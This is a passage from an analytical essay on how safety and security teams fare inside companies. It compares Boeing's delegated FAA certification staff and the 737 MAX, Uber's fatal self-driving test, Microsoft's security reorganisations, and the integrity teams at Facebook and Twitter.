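BP's regulator inspected its refinery from outside, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every American airliner, relies on the manufacturer's own employees for much of its checking. More than 1,000 Boeing employees do this work. The law lets them refuse approval, a power BP's process safety staff never had, but many of them reported pressure from inside the company before two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Uber's self-driving car unit had no safety division when one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. The two companies allow a rough comparison between having a safety function that lacks power and having none.

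### How Boeing employees act for the regulator

Congress first let the government delegate this kind of work in the 1920s, and Boeing has held its present type of authorisation since 2009. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, an expert panel's report that Congress ordered after the crashes, sets out the rules. For a new design, delegation works roughly like this:

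1. Boeing, as the applicant, designs a system and prepares documents to show that it meets the FAA's requirements.
2. The FAA decides which documents to review itself and which to leave to Boeing's delegated staff, known as unit members.
3. A unit member with the right expertise examines the documents and can approve or reject them in the FAA's name.
4. An FAA office audits the unit members' work.

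While making such a decision, a unit member is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. But Boeing pays the unit members, and many of them also have ordinary engineering duties there. They have a form of stop authority over Boeing, but they report through the company.

The main argument for the arrangement is that the people who best understand a new system usually work for the company that designed it. The FAA has about 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing. The FAA could not repeat all of Boeing's analysis.

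The FAA's own specialists can find it hard to uphold a refusal. Letters published by the House Transportation Committee (2019) show that on 22 February 2019 the FAA office overseeing Boeing rejected part of a safety assessment about lightning igniting fuel in the 787's wings. The office objected that the assessment left out some features that had no backup protection. Boeing appealed three days later, and on 1 March the office accepted its position, explaining that earlier guidance reasonably supported Boeing's reading and that the FAA had applied it consistently since it first certified the 787. The reversal may have been correct, but Boeing overturned a written refusal from its regulator in only a week, and a unit member on Boeing's payroll is in a weaker position than the FAA's specialists.

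### The 2016 survey of delegated staff

In November 2016, while it was certifying the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed its delegated staff about "undue pressure". A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress. According to the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), more than 520 people took part and 39% believed they had experienced such pressure. Of those, 80%, or nearly a third of all respondents, had experienced it more than once.

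Respondents blamed heavy workloads, schedules and their dual role. *From WSJ*, a forum copy of a Wall Street Journal story, quotes a warning in Boeing's presentation of the results that "conflict can occur" when employees develop a technical proposal and then have to approve it. It also quotes a survey statement that 29% agreed with, "concerned about consequences if I report potential undue pressure".

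Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% of respondents understood how to report pressure. He acknowledged that Boeing felt competitive pressure every day but said it never took priority over safety. The 97% figure is only partly reassuring, because someone can know how to report a manager and still be afraid to do it.

The survey is limited as evidence about the crashes because it covered several airliners, as Davis (2019) noted. It also measured what people perceived, so it can't show that anyone approved something unsafe. A Boeing board member said an internal review had found no undue pressure that would have compromised safety.

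Boeing responded to the results by planning clearer definitions, revised training, and a new reporting tool for the second quarter of 2017, and it intended to let anyone submit a concern. These steps did not bring the numbers down. *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary*, a 2022 story by Gates, gives the results of two later surveys.

| Survey of delegated staff | Perceived pressure or interference | Feared consequences for reporting it |
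|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | 44% | 37% |
| 2022 | Almost 14% | 24% |

The crashes may have made people more willing to describe their experience as pressure in 2019, and the surveys were probably worded differently. Even so, the fall by 2022 was large, and it came after Boeing reorganised the unit. Fear of retaliation fell much less than reported pressure.

### What Boeing did with engineers' concerns about the MAX

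The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air. In both crashes, a false reading from that sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

In June 2016 Boeing engineers questioned whether pilots would struggle if MCAS kept activating. The House committee found that their colleagues largely dismissed such concerns or did not address them adequately. According to a Boeing requirements document, pilots in a simulator typically reacted to an MCAS failure in about four seconds, but if a pilot took more than ten seconds, the result was catastrophic. Boeing did not give the failure its most serious rating, and after the first crash it told the FAA it had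 followed the normal process.

The FAA's draft review in early 2019 found that Boeing's handling of MCAS complied with the rules. Even a unit member with complete freedom might therefore have approved the system, if that person shared the assumption that pilots would react quickly. Similarly, safety staff and managers at NASA had learned the same mistaken view of the shuttle's foam.

Some engineers also wanted the MAX to have synthetic airspeed, a system that calculates the aircraft's speed from other data and so helps to detect a faulty sensor. Boeing already used it on the 787. One of those engineers, Curtis Ewbank, later filed an internal ethics complaint saying that managers had rejected it because of its cost and possible effect on pilot training. The House committee reached the same conclusion.

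DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation, wrote that Boeing was marketing the MAX in 2014 as a plane that needed no simulator training, years before the FAA decided what training pilots would need. A new safety feature that required simulator sessions would have broken that promise. Ewbank said it was impossible to be certain that synthetic airspeed would have prevented the crashes, so the case is better evidence of how Boeing made decisions than of what caused the accidents.

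Schedule pressure also affected the factory at Renton, near Seattle, where Boeing assembled the MAX. Ed Pierson, a senior manager there, warned the head of the 737 programme in the summer of 2018 that workers were exhausted and quality was slipping, and recommended pausing production. Boeing kept increasing output. Pierson retired that August. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive and then, less than three weeks before the second crash, to every member of the board. He says no director replied.

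Boeing answered that Pierson had met the head of the programme in person, that he had not identified a particular defect, and that senior executives had reviewed his concerns in detail. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described had contributed to either crash. But Muilenburg confirmed that Boeing had not slowed the line in response to Pierson's warnings. Boeing did not cut production from 52 aircraft a month to 42 until April 2019. When it stopped the line in January 2020, it had about 400 undelivered aircraft in storage.

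### A new safety organisation and a new law

Boeing's board created a permanent safety committee in 2019. The company set up a product safety organisation whose leader reported to both the chief engineer and that committee, and it had all its engineers report up to the chief engineer instead of the heads of business units. In 2021 it appointed a chief aerospace safety officer and separated the administration of the delegated unit from the design engineers. It added an ombudsperson for unit members in 2022. Gates reported that the new safety officer, Mike Delaney, led a weekly safety review with the chief executive.

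Congress made some changes that Boeing could not reverse. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. It requires the FAA to approve each new unit member, whereas manufacturers could previously choose their own. It bars supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with unit members' work, for example by threatening or berating them, and lets the FAA seek a civil penalty if they do. It also extends whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers.

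These rules resemble the federal protection for quality staff at nuclear plants. They work best against provable conduct, such as a threat in an email. A manager who gives a unit member duller assignments or a slightly smaller raise leaves much weaker evidence.

### What the expert panel found

The law also required an independent review, which was completed in 2024. From March 2023 to February 2024, the review panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

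The panel thought the reorganisation had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with unit members or retaliate against them. But managers could still do so through pay and furlough rankings, which determine whom a company sends home first. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their managers had treated them differently or made unrequested changes to their assignments. The supervisor who influenced an engineer's pay and career also took part in the yearly audit of that engineer's work for the FAA.

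The new reporting line was only partly in effect. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones, and the written procedures still described the old structure. This resembles what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, although an unfinished reorganisation would look much the same for a while. The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether its protections for unit members worked, but Boeing supplied none.

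Many employees did not understand the company's safety management system, its formal process for finding and reducing risks. Boeing kept changing the documents, and one revision of the main manual was explained only as "Major Rewrite". Staff were unsure which reporting channel to use and doubted that the official one, Speak Up, was anonymous. Most preferred to tell their manager. That can work with a good manager, but the panel could not confirm that anyone recorded and resolved those reports. In some cases, a manager could end up investigating a complaint from within their own chain of command.

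Safety played a small role in executives' pay. Product safety accounted for about 4% of the 2022 annual bonus award, less than the 10% that BP had given to safety at Texas City. A separate long-term award required executives to complete a course on the safety management system.

The panel blamed the FAA as well as Boeing. Some FAA employees described agreements between Boeing and FAA managers that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's unit members without consulting them. Under those conditions, a unit member who rejects a design risks annoying their employer and being overruled anyway.

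The panel relied mainly on interviews, so it could say that fear of retaliation existed but not how common it was. The 2022 survey gives some indication. Boeing sent it to just over 1,000 delegated engineers and 71% answered, so about 170 of them feared retaliation. Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who ran the survey for Boeing, said that about 20% of employees report such fear at a typical multinational. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, called Boeing's figure "a terrible result". Dostert has the better argument, because these engineers approve aircraft on behalf of the government and most employees of a multinational do not.

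The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations (44 for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both), according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, weeks before the panel's report came out, a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. The plug filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need.

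The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, finished its inquiry in June 2025. Workers at the Renton factory had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets. Nobody recorded this, and the plug was put back without the four bolts that held it in place. The NTSB blamed Boeing for not giving workers enough training, guidance and supervision to follow its procedure for removing parts, and criticised the FAA's oversight. The NTSB also found that Boeing's safety management system had been inadequate in the two years before the accident and had not identified the risk. Boeing said that it regretted the accident and was continuing to strengthen safety and quality.

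Most of the reforms after the crashes had concerned engineers and design. A chief aerospace safety officer with weekly access to the chief executive did not prevent a missing record on the factory floor, in the plant Pierson had warned about more than five years earlier. The new organisation may still have been useful, because the officer may have prevented design errors that never became public.

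The FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. AM 590 The Answer's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* reports that output fell well below that limit in 2024, partly because of a strike, and reached it in the second quarter of 2025. Kelly Ortberg, who became chief executive in August 2024, told Congress that Boeing would not speed up unless its production system was stable, according to Fortune (2025). In October 2025 the FAA raised the limit to 42.

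The cap probably did more for Boeing's quality staff than another internal office would have. The company could not increase production until it satisfied the FAA, so production managers had a reason to want better quality. The Navy had used the same method when it restricted how deep its submarines could dive until their safety work was finished. The FAA also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, a trivial amount for a company of Boeing's size.

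### Boeing gets its authority back

The FAA never ended delegation at Boeing, even after the crashes. It took back only the job of issuing the final airworthiness certificate that each aircraft needs before delivery, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after production defects. Boeing's unit members kept approving designs, the kind of work that had gone wrong with MCAS.

FAA officials tried to return the job of issuing certificates to Boeing in August 2023. View from the Wing reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general later criticised the plan because it had no objective criteria and relied on only three inspections for the 787. The FAA was more careful after the door plug accident. The FAA (2025) announced that from 29 September 2025 Boeing and the agency would issue certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks.

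This gave the FAA a useful comparison, since the same factories produced the aircraft in both sets of weeks. According to the FAA (2026), quality findings over eight months were similar whether its inspectors or Boeing's staff signed the certificates, and on 20 July 2026 it returned the job to Boeing for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. The result suggests that Boeing's staff were about as strict as the FAA's inspectors during the trial. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing them and had a strong reason to do well, so the trial is weaker evidence of how strict its staff will be in a few years if deliveries fall behind.

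The FAA plans to keep inspecting the production lines and monitoring Boeing's safety culture. In May 2025 it renewed the company's wider delegation for three years, so Boeing will have to apply again in 2028. Each renewal gives the FAA a chance to impose conditions, which matters because Boeing could reorganise its safety office at any time.

### Uber's test cars in Arizona

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, tested modified Volvos on public roads with an operator at the wheel who was supposed to take over if the software failed. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

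The NTSB reported in 2019 that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. The last safeguard was the operator, who was looking at her phone.

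The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. The unit had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager responsible for assessing risks. In late 2017 it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Uber said the second person had mainly recorded data, but a colleague in the next seat could also have noticed the phone. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but Uber rarely checked the recordings.

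People who watch a road for hours while a computer drives tend to stop paying attention, and the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk. Uber had no safety staff to address it. A safety manager would normally have had to assess the change to one operator, and could have had someone watch a sample of the recordings each week. Boeing's record suggests that Uber's executives could have overruled such a manager. But checking recordings takes little work and delays nothing, so this advice would have been easy to accept.

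Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the Uber unit's testing operations, emailed executives and lawyers to warn them about safety problems. He wrote that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February" and that some operators seemed to lack proper vetting or training. He wanted Uber to run far fewer cars and put a second person back in each one. The news site The Information published the email that December.

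The accidents in Uber's records are milder than Miller's account suggests. The records list 37 crashes in self-driving mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Miller may have been counting minor damage and accidents while people were driving. The NTSB's findings largely support what he said about operators, though. Uber had only five days to act on his email, but a safety manager would at least have had the job of collecting those reports before a departing manager did.

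When The Information published the email, Uber replied that its whole team was focused on returning to the road safely. By then it had stopped testing for about nine months. It had also put a second operator back in each car, installed a system that monitored operators' attention in real time, set up a safety team and recruited outside advisers. Uber told investigators that, in a simulation of the crash, its revised software began braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber ran that test itself on a crash it already understood, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle unfamiliar situations. The NTSB considered the new measures a good start and recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system.

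Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

In December 2020 Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, in which it also invested $400 million. The safety team was only about two years old, and Uber's cars had not yet returned to testing at close to their earlier scale. Nobody can tell whether Uber would have kept the second operators once they became one of the main costs of expanding.

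## Security teams at Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook, 2002 to 2026

Trustworthy Computing, the group responsible for Microsoft's software security, worked as a central team for more than twelve years before Microsoft moved it into a product division in 2014. That is the longest test of such a team in a software company. Uber's self-driving safety team, by comparison, was about two years old when Uber sold the self-driving unit. Security staff guard against attackers rather than accidents, but following their advice also takes time and money, so product managers have the same reasons to resent it as they do safety advice.

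### Bill Gates's memo

In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms, which were self-spreading programs, exploited flaws in Microsoft's software. That December Michael Howard, a security specialist at the company, spent two hours explaining to Bill Gates, its founder, how such flaws work, and gave him a book on secure programming. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Howard recalls that Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had read it.

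On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates told all full-time Microsoft employees in a memo that security now came before new features. His reason was commercial: customers would not use the company's planned internet services unless they trusted its software. The Register printed the memo in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) and suspected it was a public relations exercise.

But Microsoft soon took the expensive step of halting development of its main software while whole product teams took security training and searched their code for flaws, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*. Lipner and Howard (2005) wrote in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that these "security pushes" disrupted schedules and would have been much harder without active support from top management.

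### The Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft turned the pushes into a permanent process called the Security Development Lifecycle. At the start of a project, the product team asked the central security team for an adviser, known internally as a "security buddy", who stayed until release. During design, the product team did threat modelling, which means listing what attackers might want and how they could reach it. Later, automated tools searched the code for common mistakes, and testers fed the software malformed data to see whether it broke.

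The central team carried out a Final Security Review two to six months before the software was finished. Reviewers interviewed the product team, tried to break into major products, and re-examined bugs that developers had first labelled as security problems but later judged harmless. Re-examining those bugs guards against the kind of mistake NASA made when it decided that foam striking the shuttle was harmless.

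Software covered by the process could not ship without this review, but the review Lipner and Howard describe was less than a veto. It gave the product team and top management an assessment of how well the software would resist attack, so the central team could hold a product back only if senior executives backed the team. The review evidently had some influence, because the first one led to changes in the default settings of Windows Server 2003 before release.

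By 2005 the process was mandatory for about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped, Howard told eWeek. The exceptions included stand-alone games for young children. Microsoft kept the central team small so that product teams remained responsible for fixing their own software.

### Did the software get safer?

Windows Server 2003 was the first operating system that Microsoft built with most of the process. Its web server needed one security bulletin in its first two years, for a component that was not installed by default. Lipner and Howard also compared equal periods before and after security pushes on a database and an email server, and reported significant improvements in both. Jeff Jones, a Microsoft security strategist, later counted 119 publicly known vulnerabilities in Windows XP in its first year and 66 in its successor, Windows Vista, or 45% fewer. Dark Reading's *Making Windows Secure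 From The Ground Up* credits the process with reducing critical vulnerabilities in 2011 to their lowest level in five years.

These are mostly Microsoft's own figures, and they count the flaws that people found, which depends on how many people looked and how good their tools were. According to Herald Business' *After developers, security is next*, Microsoft fixed 570 vulnerabilities in one regular update in July 2026, the most in its history. By then it was using AI to search its code, so the higher count does not show that the code had become worse. For the same reason, a falling count is weak evidence that code has become better. The process probably helped, since several products improved after adopting it, but nobody can say by how much. Lipner and Howard themselves thought it too early for firm conclusions.

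### The 2014 reorganisation

In September 2014 Microsoft dissolved Trustworthy Computing as a separate group. Some of the group's staff were among 2,100 employees the company laid off that week, SecurityWeek reported, while most moved to the Cloud and Enterprise division or the legal department.

Scott Charney, who led the group, explained the change in Microsoft's *Looking forward trustworthy computing* (2014). The old process suited boxed products that shipped every three years, but Microsoft was moving to online services that engineers changed constantly. Charney argued that every part of the company had accepted responsibility for security, and that working inside an engineering division would speed up decisions. He wrote that he had designed the changes himself and that they did not mean a weaker commitment.

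Charney would have found it hard to say anything else in public during a round of layoffs, but the argument about online services was sound. He also kept his job, and his team kept company-wide responsibility for the Security Development Lifecycle. For that part of the group, the change was closer to a new reporting line than a complete dissolution. The weakness of the new line was that the team now belonged to a division whose products it was supposed to check, as Marshall's quality office had at NASA.

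### The stolen key

In May and June 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the email accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and outside experts that the US government had set up to study major hacks, published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

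An online service recognises a user by a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The hackers had somehow obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could forge tokens. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But after a large outage that year, it stopped replacing such keys by hand and had not finished a system to replace them automatically. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let the hackers use it to open government and business email too.

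The State Department discovered the intrusion using detailed logs that Microsoft charged extra for. That September, Microsoft published a probable explanation of the theft. It soon realised it had no evidence for that explanation, but took six months to correct it. By the time the board reported, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

The Cyber Safety Review Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and concluded that the company had drifted from the principles in Gates's memo. The board's strongest evidence came from competitors such as Google, which replaced keys automatically where it could and kept a record of the passes it issued, which would expose a forgery. So other companies in the same business had found such precautions practical.

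This does not show that the 2014 reorganisation caused the intrusion. The two were almost nine years apart, and Microsoft's products, leaders and attackers all changed in that time. The board gave seven reasons for its verdict on the culture, and the reorganisation was not one of them. Some of the weakness also dated from when Trustworthy Computing was still a separate group. The board faulted Microsoft for not redesigning its login systems after attacks in 2009 and 2011 showed that hackers wanted such keys.

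The 2021 decision to stop replacing keys is the best place to look for an effect of the reporting line. The reporting line would matter a great deal if a product manager overruled a security official's objection. But if the security staff agreed because they feared another outage, a separate security team might have agreed too.

In June 2024, ProPublica reported a clearer case of overruling at Microsoft. Andrew Harris, a former employee, said he had warned colleagues for years about a weakness in the company's login software, and that managers resisted fixing it partly because they feared losing government business. Russian hackers later used the weakness in the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020. Microsoft replied that it takes every security report seriously. The dispute came after 2014, but managers also had commercial reasons to resist security work before then.

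### Central control returns

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the board reported, and expanded it in May 2024. Chief executive Satya Nadella told employees in *Prioritizing security above all else* to choose security when it conflicted with other priorities, much as Gates had in 2002.

This time Microsoft also promised to tie part of senior leaders' pay to security milestones, according to The Stack's *Microsoft unleashes new deputy CISOs promises 100 changes*. Brad Smith, the company's president, told Congress that security would decide a third of the individual-performance part of these leaders' bonuses. Because that is a third of only one part of the bonus, it can't be compared directly with the figures for BP and Boeing. Nadella also asked for a smaller bonus for the 2024 financial year and received $5.2 million, but his total pay rose to about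 $79 million, mostly in shares.

Microsoft also appointed deputy chief information security officers, each responsible for one part of the company, and a council to coordinate them. Mark Russinovich, the deputy for Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, told SecurityWeek that no single person could know enough about every product to judge its risks. He was also Azure's chief technology officer. This gave Azure's security a knowledgeable and senior advocate, but he had the kind of dual role that Boeing's delegated engineers found difficult.

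An early test came in May 2024, when Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves images of the user's screen. Outside researchers quickly showed that attackers could easily read the stored data, and in June Microsoft postponed the release to redesign it. The company put security before the feature only after outsiders had found a problem that an internal review should have caught.

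By April 2025 the initiative had used the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). Thurrott rejected the company's claim that this was the largest security effort in history, because the initiative, unlike the 2002 campaign, had not stopped work on Microsoft's main products. The review board had asked Microsoft to consider giving new cloud features a lower priority until security improved.

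In February 2026 Hayete Gallot replaced Charlie Bell as Microsoft's head of security, reporting to the chief executive. In *Updates in two of our core priorities*, Nadella (2026) wrote that Bell had wanted to return to hands-on engineering, and praised Gallot's experience of building products and serving customers. Much of the announcement was about sales of Microsoft's security products. A security chief who also runs a large business has influence and a budget, but has to divide their attention between protecting Microsoft's own systems and selling security products to others.

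By July Gallot had removed at least nine vice-presidents and cut hundreds of jobs from a security workforce of about 10,000, Herald Business reported, citing The Information. Teams that develop AI security products grew while traditional security units shrank. NDTV's *Top Microsoft Executives Replaced In Major AI Overhaul* says that Microsoft declined to comment and that it was laying off 2.1% of its whole workforce. At that rate the security division would have lost about 210 jobs, so "hundreds" could mean a cut in line with the company average or one several times larger.

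Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) counts three of the initiative's objectives as achieved, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. Company leaders told Geller (2026), in *Accountability, oversight and AI*, that the change of culture was producing results. They may be right, but Microsoft chose the objectives and assessed its own progress. The review board could not check that assessment, because in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

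### Yahoo and Facebook

Alex Stamos became Yahoo's chief information security officer in 2014 and left in June 2015. In 2016, Reuters reported that Yahoo had built software to search all its users' incoming email for information that US intelligence officials wanted. Former employees said that chief executive Marissa Mayer and the company's top lawyer had asked the email engineers to write the program without telling the security team. Security staff found it within weeks and at first thought hackers had installed it. Stamos reportedly resigned when he learned that Mayer had approved it, and told his staff that a flaw in the program could have let hackers read the stored messages.

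Yahoo called the report misleading and said no such scanning existed on its systems. The order was secret, so outsiders cannot check most of the details. If the account is right, Yahoo's managers did not have to overrule the security team because they never consulted it. A rule requiring central review of all new software would have made the program harder to hide. Secrecy may have given the lawyers a reason to tell few people, but it did not require them to exclude the person responsible for protecting the email.

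Stamos moved to Facebook as chief security officer. In March 2018, the New York Times reported that he had argued for telling the public more about Russian activity on the site. It also reported that managers had reassigned his daily duties the previous December and that his team had shrunk from 120 people to three. Stamos said he was still fully engaged, but that his role had changed to focus on new risks and election security. He left that August. Facebook did not replace him, so its security work continued without an executive dedicated solely to it. The company explained that it had embedded its security engineers, analysts and investigators in product and engineering teams.

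In September 2018, soon after Facebook reorganised its security staff, hackers stole tokens that gave them access to about 30 million accounts. The flaw they used entered the code in July 2017, when Stamos still had his central team, so the timing of the breach is weak evidence that the reorganisation caused it.

### Embed the security staff or keep them together?

The case for embedding is strong. A designer can change a risky plan in an afternoon, while a reviewer who arrives two months before release can only ask for expensive repairs. Lipner and Howard, who ran a central review, agreed that if its break-in tests found many flaws, the earlier work had failed. Embedded staff also know the product, and the programmers beside them have less excuse to treat security as someone else's job. Speed matters too, as Charney noted, because engineers who change a service many times a day cannot wait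 weeks for a review. eWeek's *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* quotes the argument that involving security staff in the business from the start avoids the frustration caused when a separate group demands changes.

The main drawback of embedding security staff in product teams is that nobody sees the whole system. The 2023 hackers needed both an old key and a flaw that let a consumer key open business accounts, and a team responsible for only one of these could have thought it tolerable. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) acknowledges that the worst security failures rarely come from a single missing control. Embedded staff who answer to product managers also risk their careers when they delay launches, and there may be nobody outside the product team who can block a launch.

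These problems come mostly from whom security specialists report to, and much less from where they sit. Microsoft's security buddies worked with product teams but belonged to a central group, and BP adopted a similar arrangement after Deepwater Horizon. Embedding specialists without a central group can work for flaws that are confined to one product and show up quickly, provided that product's managers pay for the repairs. It works much less well for rare dangers that affect several products. A central team needs specialists close enough to the work to hear about a feature like Microsoft's Recall or Yahoo's email scanner before engineers build it, and executives who will support a delay.

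Automation removes part of the bottleneck, because a central team can write a rule once and have the company's software tools enforce it on every change. By July 2026 Microsoft had set 83% of its pipelines, the automated systems that build and release its software, to block code packages from unapproved sources. Reviewers don't have to reject each violation themselves, but someone still has to decide who may grant exceptions. NASA's shuttle rules were also strict, but the agency had granted waivers for most of the critical items.

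## Integrity and trust-and-safety teams at Facebook and Twitter, 2019 to 2026

Facebook's security staff protected accounts from intruders, but much of the harm on a social network comes from people's ordinary use of their own accounts. Integrity teams, which Twitter called trust and safety, deal with that harm. They write rules about what people may post and enforce them, mostly through contract moderators and software. They also measure how the product's design spreads harmful posts, for example when it ranks posts higher because they provoke many comments. Removing one post costs the company almost nothing, but changing the ranking can reduce traffic across the whole site, which brings integrity staff into conflict with the managers responsible for growth.

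### Civic Integrity and the 2020 election

Facebook's Civic Integrity team grew out of a group that encouraged people to vote. After Russian operatives used the site to spread propaganda before the 2016 US election, the group's head, Samidh Chakrabarti, refocused it on preventing interference and misinformation. Its members took an informal oath to put the public's interest before Facebook's, according to TIME.

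For the 2020 election, Facebook prepared temporary "break glass" measures. It could limit the spread of posts that its software flagged as likely to be false or to incite violence, before anyone reviewed them. It could also make administrators approve every post in groups that repeatedly broke the rules, and it stopped recommending political groups. Such measures also catch harmless posts, which is one reason to use them only in an emergency.

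Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president of integrity, called the temporary measures a small part of a strategy that also included banning more than 890 militia-like movements (*Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, 2021). He wrote that the company had relaxed some of the temporary measures after the election as conditions returned to normal, kept others into February 2021, and permanently stopped recommending political groups.

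In December 2020, a month after the election, Facebook broke up Civic Integrity. It moved the team's roughly 300 people into a bigger organisation, Central Integrity, under Rosen, according to internal memos seen by Heath, a reporter at The Information. Heath reported that Chakrabarti, who was on leave, would probably look for another role.

Frances Haugen had joined Facebook in 2019 and led product management for the team's work on misinformation. In 2021 she gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the authorities and the press. That October she told a Senate subcommittee that the team's break-up had convinced her she needed "help from the outside". Rosen replied that Facebook had merged the team into a larger one so that methods developed for elections could help with other subjects, such as health. Monika Bickert, who ran content policy, told CNN, "We didn't dissolve that team",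 according to a transcript published by Media Matters.

Haugen and Facebook were describing the same event. It was a dissolution, because the staff kept their jobs but lost their shared manager and their single purpose. Facebook's reason was respectable and resembled the one Microsoft gave for moving its security group in 2014. But the core election team had drawn more than 300 people from across the company in 2020, and by June 2022 about 60 people focused mainly on elections while others split their time, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*, which summarises a New York Times report. Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, said that hundreds of people in more than 40 teams worked on elections. Both descriptions could be accurate, but when work is spread across 40 teams, no one is obviously responsible for it.

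It is much less clear that the break-up contributed to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, five weeks later. In April 2021, BuzzFeed News published an internal review which found that Facebook had judged the groups claiming a stolen election one at a time and had been slow to see them as a movement. A team dedicated to elections might have noticed the movement sooner. But the groups had been growing since election week, when Civic Integrity still existed, and the review attributed the failure partly to the lack of a policy for coordinated movements of real people.

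### Proposals that cost traffic

Haugen's documents and earlier leaks show how Facebook weighed its integrity staff's proposals. In one experiment, which the New York Times described in November 2020, the company asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The posts that reached the most people were more often rated bad. Engineers trained software to predict the ratings and show the bad posts lower in the feed. Users saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. The company adopted a weaker version that did not reduce visits.

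A second case reached the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. From 2018 Facebook ranked posts partly by a score called meaningful social interactions, or MSI, which gave a substantial comment 30 times the weight of a like. One component, downstream MSI, predicted how much engagement a post would get as people shared it. Integrity staff found that removing this component for posts about politics and health reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. They then proposed removing it more widely. According to Good Morning America, Haugen testified that Zuckerberg chose not to do so that April, and she said that employees' bonuses were still tied to the score. According to an internal summary obtained by the Wall Street Journal, Zuckerberg did not want the change if it materially reduced MSI.

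Facebook responded, in a statement carried by Good Morning America, that Haugen had worked there for less than two years and had no direct reports. That is a fair reason to be careful about her account of executives' motives, but not about the documents, which other employees wrote.

The staff responsible for Facebook's relations with politicians could also block proposals. BuzzFeed News reported, based on internal documents and interviews with 14 current and former employees, that the policy team under Joel Kaplan, the vice-president for global public policy, had obstructed moderation decisions and held up product launches. The team had to maintain good relations with governments, so it had an interest in how Facebook applied its rules to powerful people.

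Facebook often took its integrity staff's advice in a narrower or weaker form, and it said it had 40,000 people working on safety and security. Any company has to decide how much traffic to give up for a safety improvement. At Facebook, the pay of the people making that decision depended partly on traffic, and outsiders learned about it only because employees leaked documents.

### Peiter Zatko's complaint against Twitter

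Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, as head of security in late 2020, after teenagers took over the accounts of several famous users. The company fired him in January 2022. That July he filed a complaint with federal agencies, and it became public in August. Zatko alleged that about half of Twitter's employees had access to its live systems and user data, and that many of its servers ran outdated software. He also said that executives had told him to give the board an oral report instead of a detailed written one, and that the company had misled the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law.

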